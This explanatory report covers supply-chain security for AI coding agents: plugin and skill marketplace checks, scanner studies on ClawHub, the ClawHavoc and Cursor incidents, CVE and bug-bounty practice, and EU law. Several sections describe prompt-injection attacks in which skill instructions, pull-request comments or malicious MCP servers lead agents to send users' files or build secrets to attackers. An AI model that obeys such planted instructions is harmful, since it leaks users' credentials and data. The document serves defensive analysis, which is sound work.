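The Eclipse Foundation, which maintains Open VSX, had by then started to add checks. Its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced automated scanning of extensions at publication. Attackers still published 77 counterfeits of Visual Studio Code extensions on Open VSX in one week of summer 2026, according to TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* (2026).

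Developers also misread listings. *How to list your MCP server in Claude Connectors Directory*, a guide on the blog of the software company Tallyfy, tells readers that acceptance into Anthropic's directory "is the 'verified by Anthropic' status, full stop". Under Anthropic's current rules, however, a newly accepted server normally gets a lower label.

### What distributors promise in writing

npm and PyPI mainly host packages and confirm who may publish them. Anyone with an account can release a new package on either without a person reading it first. Both remove malware that people report, but removal from a registry does not reach every copy. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, cite a study in which malicious PyPI packages remained available from mirrors, which are copies of the registry, after their discovery. Microsoft does more for Visual Studio Code extensions,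 with its antivirus scans and virtual-machine tests.

Anthropic's Connectors Directory lists MCP servers, which Anthropic calls connectors. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as "Community". It may then choose connectors that seem especially useful and put them through "Verified" review, in which reviewers test whether each tool works. Anthropic states that verification "isn't a security audit or a guarantee of how the connector will perform". Claude Code's security documentation also states that Anthropic "does not security-audit or manage any MCP server".

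Anthropic's help page for the directory, *Connector verification*, used to say that the company had reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security". The current version replaces "security" with "compatibility". Anthropic's Software Directory Policy still says that the company reviews submissions to ensure they meet its "standards for safety, security, and compatibility". The page and the policy are consistent if the review only checks a connector against a list of rules. For instance, the policy bans hidden or encoded instructions, and a reviewer can look for those without auditing the server. But few users would guess that a security review might not include an audit.

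A developer can change a remote server's tools after the review, so Anthropic could not promise much more about the server without monitoring it continuously. Under Anthropic's terms for developers, a listing also "does not create any partnership, employment, or agency relationship".

OpenAI confirms identity more thoroughly. *Submit plugins* requires a verified developer or business identity for every public plugin, and reviewers compare that identity with the name, website and privacy policy in the listing. OpenAI reviews a plugin before it is first published. Later changes to its MCP server go live once they pass automated checks, while changes to its skills require a new upload.

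OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* describe an ecosystem "built on trust", in which people expect safe experiences. But OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* leaves much of the security work to developers, who should "run security reviews before launch" and check every input to their servers. OpenAI also restricts hooks, which it says work only in plugins that people install manually in the Codex desktop app. The formatting plugin therefore could not have delivered its hook through the public directory.

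ClawHub, the skill registry of the OpenClaw project, runs three scanners on each skill and publishes a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

| Distributor | What it checks | What remains unchecked or up to others |
|---|---|---|
| npm | The publisher's account or build job; staged releases for malware | Whether the author is honest |
| PyPI | The publisher's account or build job | Reading the code before installation |
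| Visual Studio Marketplace | Each version for malware; names that imitate popular extensions | What an extension does with the editor's full permissions |
| Anthropic's Connectors Directory | Compliance with its policy; for Verified connectors, whether each tool works | Security audits; changes after the review |
| OpenAI's plugin directory | The publisher's identity; the plugin before first publication; later server changes, automatically | Security reviews of the developer's own servers |
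| ClawHub | Bundled files, risky patterns and the meaning of the instructions | What a skill does when it runs |

### Why agent skills are harder to scan

Developers of scanners for npm packages can assume that any harmful behaviour is in the code. In a skill, a sentence such as "read the user's private key and upload it to this address" can do the same harm, because the agent may carry it out with its own tools. A scanner that only looks for dangerous function calls would miss that sentence.

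The harm may also appear only when the instructions and code are read together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill for editing presentations. Its instructions tell the agent to run a backup script on each finished file, which sounds routine. The script sends whatever file it receives to a web server, as many legitimate upload tools do. Together, the instructions and script send every presentation the user edits to a stranger.

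A scanner also has to determine whether the user would want the behaviour. Sending private messages to an outside service may be theft, or it may be the skill's advertised purpose. An author can make theft look like an advertised feature by mentioning the transfer somewhere in a long description.

### What a clean verdict means on ClawHub

Koc and colleagues studied the latest public versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills, collected on 31 May 2026. They compared three scanners and the registry's final verdict. A language model produces that verdict from the scanners' results and other records, such as where the skill came from. The last column of the table covers the 206 skills that received a malicious verdict.

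| Scanner | What it looks for | Skills flagged | Malicious verdicts it had flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and web addresses with bad reputations, using about 70 antivirus engines and other services | 5,225 (7.7%) | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords | 4,434 (6.6%) | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities that could give a skill too much power | 32,856 (48.7%) | 6.8% |

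Of the 35,600 skills that at least one of the three scanners flagged, 82% were flagged by only one scanner and just 468 by all three. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged.

This last figure exaggerates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged so many skills that its overlap with static analysis could not have exceeded about 13.5%, and it flagged four in five of the skills that static analysis flagged. Comparing VirusTotal with static analysis gives better evidence of disagreement, because they flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common.

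Employees of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, wrote the study. They attribute the disagreement to the scanners' different purposes, not to defects. Those purposes explain much of the disagreement, but the study cannot show how often each scanner was wrong, because it compares them with an automated verdict instead of human judgement. VirusTotal's score in the last column is also high partly because the model received VirusTotal's results before producing its verdict.

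A "passed" label means little unless the user knows which scanner the skill passed. SkillSpector raised no alarm for 192 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict. VirusTotal missed 56 of the 206 and flagged 1,847 skills that the registry judged clean. No scanner raised an alarm for 50 of the malicious skills, and the model's verdict on those was based on the other records.

A skill can also have a lot of power and still get a clean verdict. One skill uses the user's existing login to copy their meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the registry called it clean because it openly describes what it does. Another skill, which controls a Roku television device, received a suspicious verdict even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it, because it could also accept commands through channels it did not properly disclose.

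The registry classified 25,504 skills, or 37.8%, as suspicious, which means someone should review them before trusting them. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take one person more than three years of full-time work, and authors would publish new versions in the meantime.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Zhao and colleagues built SCS, a scanner that connects a skill's instructions with its code. A language model first translates each instruction into simple program statements, such as reading a file or sending data to an address. SCS then links these statements to the bundled scripts and applies fixed rules to trace where sensitive data can go. In the presentation skill, it can trace the finished file from the instructions through the backup script to the server.

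In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, SCS found an average of 95.2% of the malicious skills across five language models but wrongly flagged an average of about a quarter of the harmless ones. SkillSpector found 88.2% in the same test and wrongly flagged about half of the harmless skills. SkillSpector's much lower score on ClawHub's malicious skills may reflect how the registry uses it, since Koc and colleagues list "unseen bundled code" among its blind spots.

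SCS then flagged 2,473 of the 66,157 skills on ClawHub on 20 April 2026. After running the flagged skills and reviewing the evidence by hand, the researchers confirmed that 627 of them, about one in four, were malicious. They did not examine the other 63,684 in the same way, so the number of malicious skills SCS missed is unknown.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) designed *SkillGate* to reduce false alarms. It searches a skill file for 530 suspicious patterns and lets the file through if it finds none. Otherwise, it sends the text around each match to a language model for a decision. In a test on 1,650 files, of which 9.1% were malicious, it found 76.9% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones. Two older tools wrongly flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of the harmless files.

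Even that low error rate would produce many errors in a large registry. If SkillGate performed equally well on ClawHub's April collection, it would catch about 480 of the 627 known malicious skills and raise about 740 false alarms. The test also assumed that attackers did not know about SkillGate. An attacker who did could try to word the instructions to avoid all 530 patterns, and if that worked, the file would never reach the language model.

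### The ClawHavoc campaign

In February 2026, researchers reported a campaign on ClawHub that they named ClawHavoc. Attackers published fake productivity skills that delivered programs for stealing passwords and other credentials. According to Koc and colleagues, Koi's audit found methods that included disguising shell commands and tricking users into running installers.

Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It later raised the count to 824 as the registry grew. Li and colleagues cite a higher figure of 1,184, which was about a fifth of the skills then listed, according to Yang and colleagues. The figures evidently come from different dates or methods, so they are better evidence that the problem was large than of any exact rate.

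Two publishers accounted for 552 of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed in April. ClawHub could have stopped many of these without a better scanner, for example by limiting how many skills a new account may publish. Attackers could respond by opening more accounts, but that would take time and give the registry another pattern to look for.

By 15 July, everything malicious from those two publishers had finally been removed, and the researchers could identify only 23 of the 627 skills still in the registry.

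### The fake Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, an attacker put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an AI vendor. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy records of coding sessions, some of which contained credentials. The attacker used those credentials to get into several of Cursor's internal tools and found a credential for the marketplace there.

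Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX and serves them from a cache. The attacker replaced copies in that cache. The malware was never on Open VSX, and Anthropic had not published it, so no check by either could have caught the change. Users saw the right name and publisher because the original extension was genuine.

The tampered copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the malware collected details about the machine and tried to give the attacker permanent access. That attempt failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. The malware also installed scripts that kept running after the user removed the extension.

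The notice, dated 29 October, named version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected. Cursor's November account added version 2.1.312. A user running 2.1.312 who had checked only the first notice could have wrongly concluded that their machine was safe.

Cursor failed at hosting, the most basic of the four services, because it did not deliver the bytes that the publisher had released. If the editor had compared the extension with a signature or hash from outside the cache, it could have detected the substitution. Cursor acknowledged that the incident involved "credentials we issued, and systems we operate". It apologised, rebuilt the marketplace and checked every other extension in it.

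### Responsibility for recommendations

Cursor was clearly responsible for copies altered on its own systems, but it is less clear whether a distributor should be responsible for malware that a publisher uploaded.

One argument is that distributors benefit from plugins and encourage people to install them. TechBriefly (2025) reported that ChatGPT might recommend popular apps and that OpenAI was looking for ways to earn money from them. Anthropic appears to take no commission in its separate marketplace for business software, according to Techzine. But a distributor can benefit without taking a commission, because a wide choice of plugins makes its agent easier to sell.

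Recommending software is a stronger reason to hold a marketplace responsible for it than profiting from it. Anthropic says that Claude can suggest connectors during a chat when they suit the user's task, and that "every directory entry is included automatically". That includes Community connectors, which Anthropic has not reviewed in depth. A user who gets such a suggestion did not search for software from an unknown developer, and Koi's placeholder shows how many people may accept it without reading the description.

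Distributors can reply that nobody can reliably review tens of thousands of constantly changing items. The scanner studies support this argument. A registry that blocked everything suspicious would remove more than a third of ClawHub, while one that blocked only known malware would miss some of the worst skills. A review that misses problems may even leave users worse off than no review, if a checkmark leads them to stop checking for themselves.

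The risk of false assurance is a good reason to describe a review accurately, as Anthropic did when it narrowed the meaning of "Verified", but a weaker reason not to review. A scanner that catches three quarters of malicious skills still protects many people, including those who would never have checked the skills themselves.

Scale mostly makes it hard to vet the skills a distributor hosts, rather than the ones it recommends. A distributor may be unable to examine 67,000 skills closely, but it could recommend only the few hundred that its staff have reviewed for security and list the rest without promotion. It would then no longer send people to code it had barely examined, though new developers would find it harder to attract users and reviewers would still miss some attacks.

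The same reasoning applies to automatic updates, because a distributor that installs new versions without asking gives users no chance to check them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default automatically updates plugins from the company's official marketplace, but not those from third-party marketplaces. The formatting plugin came from a third-party marketplace, so the thief's release would have reached only those of its 1,000 users who had turned automatic updates on, updated by hand or installed the plugin after the theft.

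## Vulnerability reports, advisories and legal duties

When a distributor's checks fail, an outside researcher is often the one who notices and writes to the companies involved. Suppose a researcher finds the thief's release of the formatting plugin and reports it to the maker of the coding agent. The maker's security team acknowledges the report, which Anthropic promises to do within three business days, then tries to reproduce the behaviour and finds that the script does send credentials to a stranger. But under the written threat model, plugins run with the user's privileges, so the team closes the report without a fix and, at best, warns the marketplace.

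Suppose the researcher finds that the agent runs a plugin's hook before the user has approved the installation. The maker promised to wait for approval, so it classifies this as a vulnerability and rates its severity. Engineers prepare a fix in private and release it with an advisory, a public notice that lists the vulnerable versions and the steps users should take. The advisory usually includes a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The international CVE programme assigns one identifier to each publicly disclosed vulnerability so that makers, researchers and scanning tools can all use the same label for it.

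Makers close the reports they don't accept with a short label. Companies use these labels loosely, but they usually mean the following.

| Label | Usual meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | The report may be accurate, but the maker sees no vulnerability to fix | Anthropic, on Mindgard's report about changed project files |
| Intended behaviour, or working as designed | The program did what its maker meant it to do | Anthropic, on the stranger's branch that Immersive Labs reported |
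| Won't fix | The maker will not change the program, even if the problem is real | Google, on Plugin4Shell in Gemini CLI |
| Not applicable | The report is invalid or demonstrates nothing | Anthropic, on theoretical reports written by AI |
| Duplicate | Someone has already reported the flaw, or a planned fix covers it | Anthropic, on many ways around Claude Code's permission prompt |

A label records what the maker decided to do and doesn't show whether users are safe. Under its bounty policy, Anthropic may pay a researcher $100 if a report leads the company only to describe a risk in its documentation.

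### Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program leaves most decisions to numbering authorities, organisations that it authorises to assign CVE numbers. There are nearly 500 of them, according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects*, and many are software makers that number the flaws in their own products. As a result, the company that makes a product is often the first to judge a report of a flaw in it.

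The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. Their definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A maker's threat model is an explicit policy. An implicit policy could include what users could reasonably expect of a pin, a sandbox or a prompt, even if the maker never wrote it down.

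The authority with the most appropriate scope, usually the maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the maker declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of numbering authorities. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another authority to assign the number. If the flaw is not yet public and the maker says there is no vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute.

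A supplier's refusal is therefore not final. Under the rules, other authorities should agree when a supplier says that a vulnerability exists, but there is no equivalent rule for when a supplier says that none exists. An authority that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign a number, so that people can at least identify and discuss the issue.

Under a policy that the CVE Program (2022) adopted, disputes start with the numbering authority responsible for the product and move up through its Root. In a case that the CVE Board discussed, a vendor and a second numbering authority disagreed about whether a reported flaw was a vulnerability. The second authority took the researcher's case to MITRE, the organisation at the top of that hierarchy, and eventually published the record itself. Someone who objects to a published record can have it marked "disputed", with an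 explanation, which members of the CVE Program must include when they display the record.

The process favours patient researchers. MITRE also runs a numbering authority of last resort. When a maker refuses to assign a number after a valid dispute, the case joins the queue with all other pending requests. MITRE says that 2026 has been difficult for everyone who produces or uses vulnerability data, largely because AI has become more capable.

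### Design choices and insecure defaults

An older guide, the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, says that one person's vulnerability is "another person's intended functionality". The 2026 rules offer more guidance on these cases than earlier versions did, mainly through questions about what the default settings are and whether users know about them.

A default setting should count as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. An authority may decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. If an authorised user changes a well-documented setting, the result should not count as a vulnerability.

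Under these rules, npm's old behavior of running install scripts could go without a CVE number because nearly every JavaScript developer knew about it. Anthropic's answer to LayerX, that the user had switched the prompts off, also fits the rules. The TrustFall case is harder to decide. Anthropic documents that trusting a folder includes trusting its configuration, but the prompt's wording could leave a user surprised by what then ran, so an authority could defend either assigning a CVE number or declining to.

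Node.js follows the same logic when it treats an undocumented configuration file as a vulnerability that documentation may fix. Makers can also state in advance what their security support covers. For example, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's published criteria place the internal modules of the programming language Gleam outside the "supported security boundary", so developers who call them directly do so at their own risk.

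### Records of malicious packages

The CVE rules forbid numbering authorities from treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. A password stealer that someone uploads to npm under a plausible name works as its author intended and has no weakness to exploit.

The rules are looser for a legitimate product that somebody has made malicious, which "MAY" count as a vulnerability. In 2024, Red Hat assigned CVE-2024-3094 to a backdoor that an attacker had put into the compression library xz. The thief's release of the formatting plugin could get a CVE number on the same grounds, but the number would apply only to the plugin and not to the agent that ran it.

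The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) keeps a separate public database of malicious packages. It includes packages published through account takeover and packages whose names imitate others, but excludes vulnerability reports. Entries use the same format as the OSV vulnerability database, but their identifiers begin with "MAL-", such as MAL-2025-6812. OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* explains that tools built to look up vulnerabilities can therefore look up malware in the same way.

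A user normally responds to a CVE by installing the fixed version. After a malicious package has run, however, the user has to remove it, replace every credential it could have read and consider what else it left behind. A scanner that only matches CVE numbers will miss most malicious packages.

The database also accepts only packages from ecosystems that the OSV format supports. These include the large registries, but an agent plugin that users fetch directly from a Git repository may have no entry, in which case its users would depend on the marketplace to warn them.

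### What bug bounties ask for

A bug bounty is a programme that pays researchers for reports within a stated scope. Agent makers' scope pages are useful as threat models because they list what the maker does not consider a failure.

GitHub's page for Copilot is one of the most specific about which reports are eligible. A report earns no reward if it shows only that untrusted text influenced Copilot's output, that the coding agent read the repository it was assigned to, or that a collaborator told the agent what to do. If Copilot describes a change and the user accepts it, GitHub says that "the outcome follows from your decision". An eligible report shows the agent reaching a repository, secret or network resource outside its assignment, or getting a change into a protected branch without the required review. For GitHub's MCP server, the researcher must show the server returning data or performing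 an action that the user's token does not allow.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety programme for problems that may not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. The programme accepts reports of prompt injection if an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful at least half the time. Connectors and MCP integrations are in scope. According to DIGIT, the rules also mention unauthorised access to data and actions under someone else's account.

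| Maker | Not eligible for a reward | What a report has to show |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, for Copilot | Untrusted text that only steers the output; changes the user accepted | Access outside the assigned repository, or an action without the required confirmation or review |
| Anthropic | Dependency hijacking; compromises involving an insider; other software running files that Claude Code changed in auto-accept mode | A working demonstration with steps to reproduce it |
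| OpenAI, safety programme | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses without a demonstrable safety impact | A hijacked agent that leaks data or does harm in at least half of attempts |
| Google, for its Antigravity editor | Data theft and code execution by prompt injection through the browser agent, which Google lists as known issues | A problem that is not already on the list |

GitHub and OpenAI both reasonably want evidence that an injection has an effect, since any agent that reads outside text will sometimes follow instructions in it. But OpenAI's threshold of a 50% success rate is a better measure of how convincing a demonstration is than of how dangerous the injection is. An injection that succeeds one time in ten would still affect about 100 of 1,000 developers who each encountered it once.

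Google's handling of two reports about its Antigravity editor shows how much a specific promise changes the result. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, wrote that Google had closed one as intended behaviour. The second came from Pillar Security, which had found a way around Secure Mode, a setting meant to restrict what the agent can run. According to CyberScoop, Google received it on 6 January 2026, patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a reward. In both cases, hostile text could lead the agent to act against its user, but in the second the user had turned on a mode that Google said would prevent this.

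### Shared flaws and quiet fixes

After Anthropic rejected the TrustFall report, Utevsky found the same convention in three other agents and had nobody to report it to. A similar problem arose in April 2026 with Comment and Control, an attack in which outsiders put instructions in the titles and comments of pull requests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack worked against products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, all since patched, and that the pattern probably applies to any agent that reads such text in an environment that also holds secrets. The makers of those other agents never received a report.

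The CVE rules cover how to number vulnerabilities that affect several products. If the products are vulnerable because they share code, they share one number. If they are vulnerable because of how they use another product's function or specification, the numbering authority must determine whether it can be used securely. If so, each vulnerable product gets its own number. If not, one number covers the specification itself.

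OX Security's findings about MCP fit the first of these outcomes, because a developer who hard-codes the command uses the stdio channel safely. This supports Anthropic's view that the protocol is not the vulnerable part. But even when each product gets its own vulnerability number, each maker still has to find and repair the same mistake separately.

Fixing a vulnerability without announcing it causes a different kind of harm. Without advisories for Plugin4Shell, users had no reason to update quickly, and smaller cases get even less attention. Aikido's *@openai/codex is vulnerable to Incorrect Permission Assignment for Critical Resource*, an entry in the security vendor's database, describes a weakness in Codex's sandbox that OpenAI fixed in version 0.81.0. Aikido listed the weakness before it was publicly disclosed or had a CVE number, and rated the risk low.

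Software makers can sometimes justify fixing a flaw without publishing an advisory, because an advisory also informs attackers, and automatic updates may protect most users before they could read one. This justification is weak where companies delay updates for testing or pin versions, as they are often told to do. The CVE rules say that an authority should disclose a flaw if people other than the maker need to act on it or assess the risk, though "should" still allows the maker not to disclose it.

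### Rejected reports

If a maker rejects a report, the researcher may publish it while the program is still vulnerable. On 24 February 2026, the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company TrendAI, told OpenAI that malicious JavaScript in a repository could escape Codex's sandbox. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour by 6 April, but a week later it rejected the report as out of scope for its bug bounty. The researchers replied that they did not want a bounty and asked when a fix would come. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default Codex product. On 28 April, the Zero Day Initiative published *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) with no patch available. Its only advice was to restrict use of the product.

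OpenAI's first reason, the bounty's scope, was weak because whether a sandbox works doesn't depend on which reports the company pays for. Its second reason, that the component was optional, was relevant. A flaw in an optional component endangers fewer people, and the company may not have promised anything about that component, but its users still needed to know about the flaw.

OpenAI has accepted other reports about hostile projects. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw that let configuration in a malicious folder run code once a user opened the folder in Codex. OpenAI received the report in June, fixed the flaw and published it as CVE-2026-19593. The advisory doesn't mention whether the user had first accepted a trust prompt. OpenAI had cited the user's earlier trust in the repository when it closed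 Mindgard's report about Codex.

To protect users, Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose anything until it has confirmed the timing in writing. This makes sense while a fix is on the way, but the company has little reason to ask for silence once it has concluded that there is no vulnerability.

Makers have good reasons to reject reports quickly. Chen's hatchway posts describe years of reports whose attacker already had full control, and AI tools have made such reports easy to write. Somebody has to read each one, perhaps set up a machine to test it, and explain the decision. Anthropic therefore insists on a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports written by AI. GitHub lists the kinds of report it will close so that researchers can check before they write. A written scope saves time, but it also makes it easy to reject a report that matches an exclusion without considering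 it further. A maker could reduce that risk by deciding separately whether to pay the researcher, whether to change the program, and whether to warn users.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

A company can write its own threat model and bounty scope, but it can't set its own legal duties. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the rest will apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission published guidance in July, which Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes as non-binding.

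**Reporting.** A manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product and any severe incident that affects the product's security. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, it must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and an initial assessment within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for an incident, within a month of the initial assessment. The reports go to national incident response teams and to ENISA, which do not automatically publish them. The Act separately requires the manufacturer to inform affected users.

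The Act requires a maker to report a vulnerability when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). The test does not mention whether the vulnerability is within the scope of a bounty programme. A maker might still argue that behaviour it designed and documented is not a vulnerability, and no court has yet settled when that argument holds.

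The rule on incidents leaves less room for it, because the Act's criteria for severity include events that lead to malicious code running in a product or on a user's systems. The altered extensions on Cursor's marketplace in October would probably have met these criteria, regardless of Cursor's threat model for extensions. The formatting plugin is a harder case. Malicious code ran on users' machines, but the agent's maker could say the incident concerned somebody else's product.

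A manufacturer can still have a legal duty after closing a report as "informative". Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, says that a customer complaint or a news story can start the time limit for meeting that duty, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

**Third-party components.** If attackers exploit a flaw in a component, the manufacturer of the finished product must report it too, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. From December 2027, manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they build third-party components, including free software, into a product. The Act's recitals suggest checking whether a component gets regular security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases and running extra tests. A manufacturer that finds a flaw must tell the component's maintainer and share any patch, according to Skadden's *Get Ready*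 (2026).

The Node.js maintainers may assume that every npm package is trustworthy, but because of this duty, a company that sells a program built on Node.js can't use that assumption as an excuse to its customers. The duty covers only the components the manufacturer integrates. An agent's maker must take care in choosing a formatting plugin it bundles, but the rule on components does not obviously apply if the user adds the plugin later. Makers can therefore still use the exclusion argument for plugins that users install, which is where they use it most.

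**Open source.** The formatting plugin's author earns nothing from it and would have none of a manufacturer's duties. BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Obligations* (2026) distinguishes makers who profit from open-source software from those who only accept donations. The Act also defines open-source stewards, a category between volunteer and manufacturer. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. It must have a documented cybersecurity policy, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*. ENISA adds that stewards must report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent that they take part in development. The Act exempts stewards from its fines.

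The Act treats registries similarly. Hosting packages on an open repository does not in itself count as supplying them, so a registry would be a distributor only if it supplied the software commercially.

From December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed once an update is available, although they may delay publication for good reason while users install the update.

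### The EU Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities supervise manufacturers, while injured people can claim compensation from them under the new Product Liability Directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from that date, and earlier products stay under the old rules, according to 24hour-AR's *EU Product Liability Directive (EU PLD)*.

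Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Wolf Theiss, a law firm, says that this regime covers software for the first time. Under the directive's recitals, software is a product whether a company sells it alone or as a component of something else (European Union, 2024). Reed Smith explains that a lack of security updates can be a defect and that a company can't exclude its liability by contract. A licence that tells users to install plugins at their own risk would therefore not exclude that liability, although a clear warning may affect how much safety users were entitled to expect.

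The directive covers components within the manufacturer's control, including those that others add with its consent. Under its recitals, merely making integration technically possible or recommending a brand is not consent, so an agent's maker would probably not become liable for every plugin just by supporting plugins. The directive also does not apply to free software supplied outside a commercial activity. The formatting plugin's author is therefore not liable under it, but a company that built the plugin into a paid product could be liable for the plugin's defects.

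Most of the plugin's 1,000 users would have trouble claiming anyway. The directive allows private individuals to claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for data used for professional purposes. A developer might have a claim if the thief deleted family photographs, but an employer would have to rely on other law if the thief used stolen credentials to copy its customer database.

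## Whether automation makes running trusted code riskier

Makers who reject a report about a trusted source usually point to something a person did, such as installing a plugin or answering a prompt. Much trusted code now runs with nobody there to do either. An unattended run is an execution that no person starts or watches, such as a build job, an automatic update or an agent working alone. Some security writers argue that these runs need stricter rules than the makers' threat models provide:

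1. A person who installs or updates code by hand sometimes notices that something is wrong.
2. An unattended run removes that person.
3. Unattended runs also happen more often, fetch new releases sooner and take place near valuable credentials.
4. If an AI agent does the work, text can persuade it to run something its user never wanted.
5. A threat model written for manual use therefore does not carry over.

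Findy's *Security practices for running AI coding agents safely*, a guide for development teams, states that "automation removes the reviewer" and concludes that unattended runs need narrower permissions. Utevsky argues that opening a project can count as consent when a developer sits at a terminal and reads what the project would run, but that this convention fails when the same agent runs on a build server against a stranger's pull request.

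### What people notice

An attentive person can catch an attack that automated checks miss, as happened in May 2026. Nx makes build tools, and its Nx Console extension for Visual Studio Code has more than 2.2 million installations. According to Hsu's *Postmortem*, an attacker published a malicious version, 18.95.0, on 18 May, and it passed Microsoft's automated checks. Six minutes later a maintainer received the routine email that Microsoft sends after every upload. The maintainer was not expecting a release and took the version down within 11 minutes. Open VSX sends no such email, and the copy there stayed up for about 36 minutes.

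The person who noticed was a publisher, who knew which releases to expect. Users don't know this. The attack had begun a week earlier, when an Nx contributor ran an ordinary install command by hand in another project and noticed nothing. The command fetched one of the malicious TanStack packages, released 77 minutes before. The malware stole the contributor's GitHub token and was using it within 74 seconds. The attacker then worked in Nx's repositories for days, leaving traces in an audit log that nobody was monitoring.

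People also type the wrong names. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, report that "sklearn", a deprecated placeholder on PyPI, gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from developers who mean scikit-learn. The misspelling "tdqm", for the progress-bar library tqdm, appears in more than 960 lists of required packages on GitHub. Many of the sklearn downloads probably come from build servers, which repeatedly install a name that a person or a model got wrong once.

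People sometimes notice that something is wrong, but mostly when an event is unusual and they know what to expect. A familiar package from its usual registry gives a user little to notice, so removing the user from the installation takes away less protection than the argument suggests. More protection is lost when a release no longer involves the maintainer, and Nx now requires a second person to approve each release of the extension.

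### Build servers without a prompt

The second part of Utevsky's TrustFall study covers an attack that doesn't require anyone to press Enter. Many projects run Claude Code on a build server through Anthropic's official GitHub action, a packaged step for GitHub's build service. Claude Code skips the trust dialog there because it has no terminal to show it in. The action also enables the project's MCP servers automatically, so an attacker needs only the file that defines a server. On a laptop, the attacker would also need a second file that approves the server.

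Utevsky tested this on a repository that Adversa controlled, with a fake secret planted among the build job's environment variables. Seconds after the job started, the malicious server sent all the variables to an outside address. In a real project, those variables might include deployment keys or cloud credentials.

Anthropic's position on TrustFall was that accepting the dialog is consent to the project's configuration. On the build server, no one accepts a dialog. The best remaining defence is that an administrator chose to run the agent on pull requests and so accepted what they contain. But the administrator made that decision before the stranger's branch existed, so could not have read it. Approving a folder also covers every later commit, but here the commits can come from people outside the project and run before anyone has reviewed them.

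What an attacker gains depends on what the job can access. On public repositories, GitHub normally gives a workflow triggered from a fork (an outsider's copy of the project) no secrets and a read-only token. A maintainer who overrides this, or runs the agent on branches inside the repository, exposes much more. Utevsky recommends running the agent only on reviewed branches, keeping production secrets away from the job, and failing any pull request that changes the MCP configuration until a person has read the change. This last measure restores the human review that the agent's maker had assumed would happen.

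### Frequent updates in the formatting plugin's case

Suppose all 1,000 users of the formatting plugin let it update automatically. The thief's release is live for 6 hours before the repository's host removes it. If each user's machine updates once a day, at times spread evenly around the clock, about 250 users (6/24 of them) receive the malware. If each machine updates once every 30 days, about 8 users (6/720) receive it.

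If the author fixes the bug that let a file name run as a command, a stranger can still exploit it until the user updates. That wait averages half the interval between updates, or 12 hours for daily updates and 15 days for monthly ones.

| Update schedule | Users who receive the malicious release | Average delay before a security fix |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 250 | 12 hours |
| Monthly | 8 | 15 days |
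| Daily, with a three-day wait | 0 | 3.5 days |
| Monthly, with a three-day wait | 0 | 18 days |

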